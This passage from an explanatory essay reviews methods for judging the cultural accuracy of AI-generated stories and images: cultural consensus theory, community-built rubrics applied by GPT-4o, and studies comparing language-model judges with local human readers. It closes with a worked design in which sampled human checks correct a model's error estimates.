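
Written reasons help to tell these cases apart. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators explained their scores. Some gave the same reason but different scores, which means they noticed the same fault and differed only in how much it bothered them. Others noticed different faults in the same image, so their combined comments gave a fuller account than any one annotator's.

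### Estimating what a group knows

Cultural consensus theory gives anthropologists a more formal way to decide whether a group shares one set of answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced it for researchers who know neither the correct answers to their questions nor which informants are well informed. The theory assumes that people who know the answers will agree with one another, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

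Competence here means the probability that a person knows an answer rather than guessing it. To see how it can be estimated, suppose three readers independently answer 100 yes-or-no questions about customs in shopkeeping families, such as whether people cook khakhra fresh for breakfast.

1. **Count the matches.** Readers A and B give the same answer to 77 questions, A and C to 68, and B and C to 62.
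2. **Correct for guessing.** If *m* is the share of matching answers and *L* the number of options, the corrected figure is (*Lm* − 1)/(*L* − 1). With two options this is 2*m* − 1, which gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24.
3. **Solve for competence.** According to the theory, each corrected figure is the product of two readers' competences. A's competence is therefore √(0.54 × 0.36/0.24) = 0.9. Dividing A's other figures by 0.9 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.
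4. **Weight the answers.** Someone who knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will be right 95 per cent of the time, so the odds that A is right are 19 to 1. The odds are 4 to 1 for B and 7 to 3 for C. If A says yes while B and C say no, the odds in favour of yes are 19/(4 × 7/3), or about 2 to 1.

A majority vote would have chosen "no". The theory leads to A's answer instead, because A agrees with the other two more than they agree with each other.

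With more than three readers, the equations rarely have an exact solution, so a program finds the competences that fit best. It also tests whether the group shares one set of answers. If it does, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone should relate to that factor positively. Romney and colleagues tried this with people in a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases. On whether a disease is contagious, the main factor explained 69 per cent of the variation and the next one 8 per cent, so they shared a set of beliefs. On whether a disease needs a hot or a cold remedy, the two largest factors explained 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people related negatively to the larger one. They had no common set of answers to this question, so a majority vote would have produced answers the group did not share.

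The method needs few people. By Romney and colleagues' calculations, nine informants who know 70 per cent of the answers on average are enough to settle at least 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions with 99 per cent confidence. If they know only half the answers, it takes 23. In a test with known answers, the method correctly classified 37 of 40 general knowledge questions using the responses of four students, two of whom were poorly informed.

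But agreement shows only what a group believes. In a larger test with 41 students, most wrongly thought that an actor called Burton had starred in *Spartacus*, so the method marked that answer as correct. The method can also penalise the best-informed reader. If one of nine readers is a Tamil Brahmin who knows the Kashi Yatra wedding ritual and the other eight have never heard of it, that reader will appear the least competent on questions about it.

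Romney and colleagues designed the theory for shared knowledge and say that preferences need a different kind of model. The theory suits a question like "Would a father in such a family expect to be asked?" It does not suit "Should Nisha take the job?", because parents and daughters could agree on the first question and still disagree about this one.

### Consensus among ten models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models, using 146 questions in 12 subject areas from the World Values Survey and answers from people in ten countries. Five of the countries, including Japan and Greece, are ethnically fairly uniform, and the other five, including Malaysia and Peru, are diverse. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, were asked to predict how someone from each country would answer. Each model was given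 six versions of the prompt, producing 60 sets of answers per country.

The researchers estimated one consensus for people and another for the models, then calculated the share of questions on which the two agreed. They also subtracted the share of variation that the main factor explained among people from the share it explained among models. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

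| Subject | Same answer, diverse countries | Same answer, uniform countries | Extra agreement among models, diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, uniform countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

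On corruption and religion, the models' answers usually matched the answer people shared but overstated how widely people share it. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models' answers agreed with one another but often differed from people's. On well-being in the uniform countries, the models' answers agreed with one another much less than people's did.

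The study's design explains some of these results. The prompts asked how "someone" from a country would answer, which could lead a model to give the typical answer every time. Six answers from one model are also not independent, although the theory assumes that they are. Both problems would make the models look more uniform than a population. The low match on science is partly due to its ten-point scale, where answering 7 instead of 6 counts as a complete miss, while corruption has a four-point scale. The well-being questions ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food or medicine, which depends on experience rather than shared knowledge.

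In several subject areas, some models had higher competence than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that competence here means only closeness to the majority. A program that always gave the most typical answer would get an excellent score, although few people would answer that way. This is a reason for caution when choosing a judge, because such a program would miss the daughters' objection every time.

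### From people's criteria to a model's verdict

Hiring readers for every new batch of text is slow, so researchers have tried to collect people's criteria once and have a model apply them. The most detailed attempt, *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), concerns images. The researchers held hour-long online workshops with 27 people, of whom ten were blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine were from Tamil Nadu and eight were from Kerala. Each community considered two objects of its own. Participants said which pictures could represent an object to the public and why, then listed what a good picture must show.

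The researchers turned these comments into rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and not look like a wooden walking stick. An image had to meet every criterion to pass. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 300 new images, and a researcher who had led the relevant workshops did the same by hand. For comparison, the last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the agreement a program would have reached by rejecting every image.

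| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | Agreement | Agreement if every image is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

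GPT-4o's agreement was 78 to 88 per cent, but rejecting every image would have done at least as well for five of the six objects. Only the guide cane results are clearly better than that. GPT-4o did find some of the acceptable images, unlike a program that rejects everything, but it recognised only 22 per cent of the acceptable Pallanguzhi boards.

The results for single criteria are more useful. GPT-4o's judgements matched the researcher's 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent of the time on whether the braille dots formed valid characters. An analyst could use the model to check the cane's colour and have a person check the braille.

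The workshops added knowledge that a model lacked. When the researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics, its criteria for a braille notetaker included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. But its rubric for the saree overlapped substantially with the participants', so not every object needs a workshop.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They recruited a small convenience sample through their own networks, consulted each person only once, and tested objects in isolation rather than in whole scenes. They also left out criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape, and say that this may reproduce the dominant view. The omission is not trivial, since participants had disagreed about a third of the workshop images.

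*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests an alternative, which is to add the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority when a model judges whether text is safe. This works when the only drawback is extra caution. But if parents and daughters each set rules for judging stories about Ahmedabad, the parents might reject stories in which a daughter defies her father, while the daughters might reject those in which she obeys. A judge that applied both rules would reject nearly everything. It would be better to apply the two rubrics separately and report both results.

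### How well models judge text

*Assessing LLMs for Culturally Sensitive Communication in European Portuguese* (Vieira, Amaro and Nixon, 2026) compared how three small open models, three linguists and four people without linguistic training judged 60 sentences. Linguists had previously annotated half of the sentences as containing a problem such as an insult, a stereotype or biased framing. The best model, OpenEuroLLM Portuguese, classified 91.67 per cent of the sentences correctly, and the paper gives the three linguists' accuracy as 80 per cent.

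These two figures are probably not comparable. The experts found 80 per cent of the problematic sentences and, according to the paper, flagged no neutral sentences as a group. That would mean they classified 54 of the 60 sentences correctly (24 problematic and 30 neutral), or 90 per cent, which is about equal to the model's 55. The models also had ten worked examples in their prompt, while the people had only brief instructions.

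Naming the problem was much harder. The models' labels matched the reference only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. The experts did better but still chose a different category in 16 of 35 cases, so the mismatch is partly due to the categories. Vieira and colleagues conclude that such models are better at flagging sentences for people to check than at explaining what is wrong with them.

That study tested small models on single sentences. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) is closer to the analyst's task because it compares newer models, including GPT-5.5, with readers from five African communities as judges of AI-generated stories that combine text with other media. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of Hausa readers but only at 0.28 with those of AmaXhosa readers. No model's correlation with the AmaXhosa readers was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The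 AmaXhosa readers agreed with one another moderately well, so inconsistent ratings are unlikely to be the main cause of these results.

Agreement among the readers also varied by language, at 0.81 for Hausa and 0.33 for Xichangana, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the Xichangana readers agreed that nearly all the stories were inadequate, and differed only over which were slightly better. Agreement statistics like these are low when all the scores are close together, even if the readers share an overall opinion, so a report should also include the average scores.

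Judges can also be too generous or too strict. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and one human annotator scored 1,238 answers on four criteria. On one criterion, the model averaged 1.56 and the annotator 0.77, but they ranked the answers in much the same order (a correlation of 0.88). Subtracting the 0.79 difference from the model's scores would bring them close to the annotator's. On another criterion, the annotator gave almost every answer the lowest score, averaging 0.05, while the model averaged 0.57. Their rankings correlated at only 0.28, and subtracting the difference in averages would not change that.

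*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found the opposite bias. Native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave teaching materials higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the gap varied by language. An analyst therefore can't use a correction measured in one culture to adjust a judge's scores in another. A judge that is fluent in a language may also lack cultural competence, so *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to test linguistic and cultural competence separately.

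No published study appears to compare the leading models of December 2026 with local readers. These models may well be better judges than GPT-5.5, but the differences between communities are large enough that an analyst should check any judge on the culture in question before trusting it.

### Objections to relying on local experts

Models are uneven judges, but people have faults too. One is that they cost more than models. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) paid online annotators US$20 an hour for a task that took 42 minutes on average, or US$14 each. At that rate, a study could afford a few dozen annotators, but not enough to judge thousands of long stories. Low costs can also be the result of low pay. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants ₹500 (less than US$6).

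Some checks don't need a local expert, which saves some money. In *ExCAM* (2026), a study of an automatic measure of cultural errors, annotators who did not know a culture looked up the supposed errors in reliable sources. This was often easy, partly because they had the correct answers from the original data. Anyone can check a festival's date this way, so local experts can spend their time on tone and plausibility.

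The people who volunteer are also rarely typical. This matters a lot if the study reports what Gujaratis think, because eight students cannot represent a state of tens of millions of people. It matters less when readers are looking for mistakes that others can verify, since one person is enough to spot them. Consensus theory does not solve the problem, because eight students may agree perfectly and still know nothing about how their grandparents married.

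Authenticity is the hardest issue, because readers may reject a story about people they do not consider proper members of their culture. If most of the panel say that no decent Gujarati family would let Nisha leave, stories about families who let their daughters leave will count as errors. Even a reasonable preference can have this effect. The blind participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops wanted braille notetakers to appear with braille keyboards, although many real ones have ordinary keyboards, so accurate pictures would fail a rubric based on that preference. A partial remedy is to ask readers separately whether something could happen, whether it is common, and whether they would like to see it more often. People from the group depicted should also have a say, even if they are a small minority.

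Finally, readers in different countries may apply different standards. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) gives annotators in every location the same form, with three people per reply, and reports agreement by location. Agreement was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but this does not show that annotators in the two countries were equally strict. The Bangladeshi annotators could all be severe and the Singaporean ones all lenient, and each group would still agree internally. To compare countries, an analyst needs a common reference point for readers' verdicts, and stories by local writers can provide one.

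### A few experts checking a large analysis

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 AI-generated stories about shopkeeping families in Ahmedabad and 1,000 about similar families in Gothenburg, and wants to know what share contain a cultural error. The analyst hires eight readers in each city. They first agree on criteria using a separate set of stories, so that the test does not reuse the examples used to write the criteria. A model then applies the criteria to all 2,000 stories and flags 300 from each city.

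The readers check a random sample of 50 flagged and 100 unflagged stories from their own city, without knowing which were flagged. Two people read each story, and it counts as faulty if they agree on at least one error after comparing their reasons.

| | Ahmedabad | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty stories among the 50 flagged | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Faulty stories among the 100 unflagged | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
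| Estimate for the 300 flagged stories | 240 | 120 |
| Estimate for the 700 unflagged stories | 140 | 35 |
| Estimated faulty stories in 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 155 (15.5%) |

Using the model alone would have given an error rate of 30 per cent for both cities. After the readers' corrections, the rates are 38 per cent for Ahmedabad and 15.5 per cent for Gothenburg, with margins of error of about 6 and 5 percentage points respectively. Readers have to check unflagged stories as well as flagged ones, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal that the model had missed 140 of the 380 faulty stories about Ahmedabad.

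The model reduces the amount of reading only modestly. Readers in Ahmedabad checked 150 stories, and without the model they would have had to check about 220 randomly chosen ones to reach the same precision. The model is more useful for finding examples of errors, since four out of five stories it flags about Ahmedabad contain a real error.

To see whether one city's readers are stricter, the analyst mixes in 30 stories by local writers. If the readers find errors in six of these in Ahmedabad and three in Gothenburg, the share of stories with errors is 18 percentage points higher for the models than for the local writers in Ahmedabad, and 5.5 points higher in Gothenburg. Thirty stories give only a rough figure, but it is better than assuming that both panels have the same standards.

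Bhagat and colleagues allowed two hours for five stories, or 24 minutes per story. At that rate, reading 180 stories twice takes 144 hours per city, or 18 hours per reader, and costs US$2,880 at US$20 an hour. Having two people read all 1,000 stories would cost US$16,000.

In Ahmedabad, each pair of readers could be a parent and a grown daughter. If only one of the two objects to another 25 stories, and in 22 of those it is the daughter, the analyst should report this pattern next to the 38 per cent. Using a third reader to break the ties would hide it.
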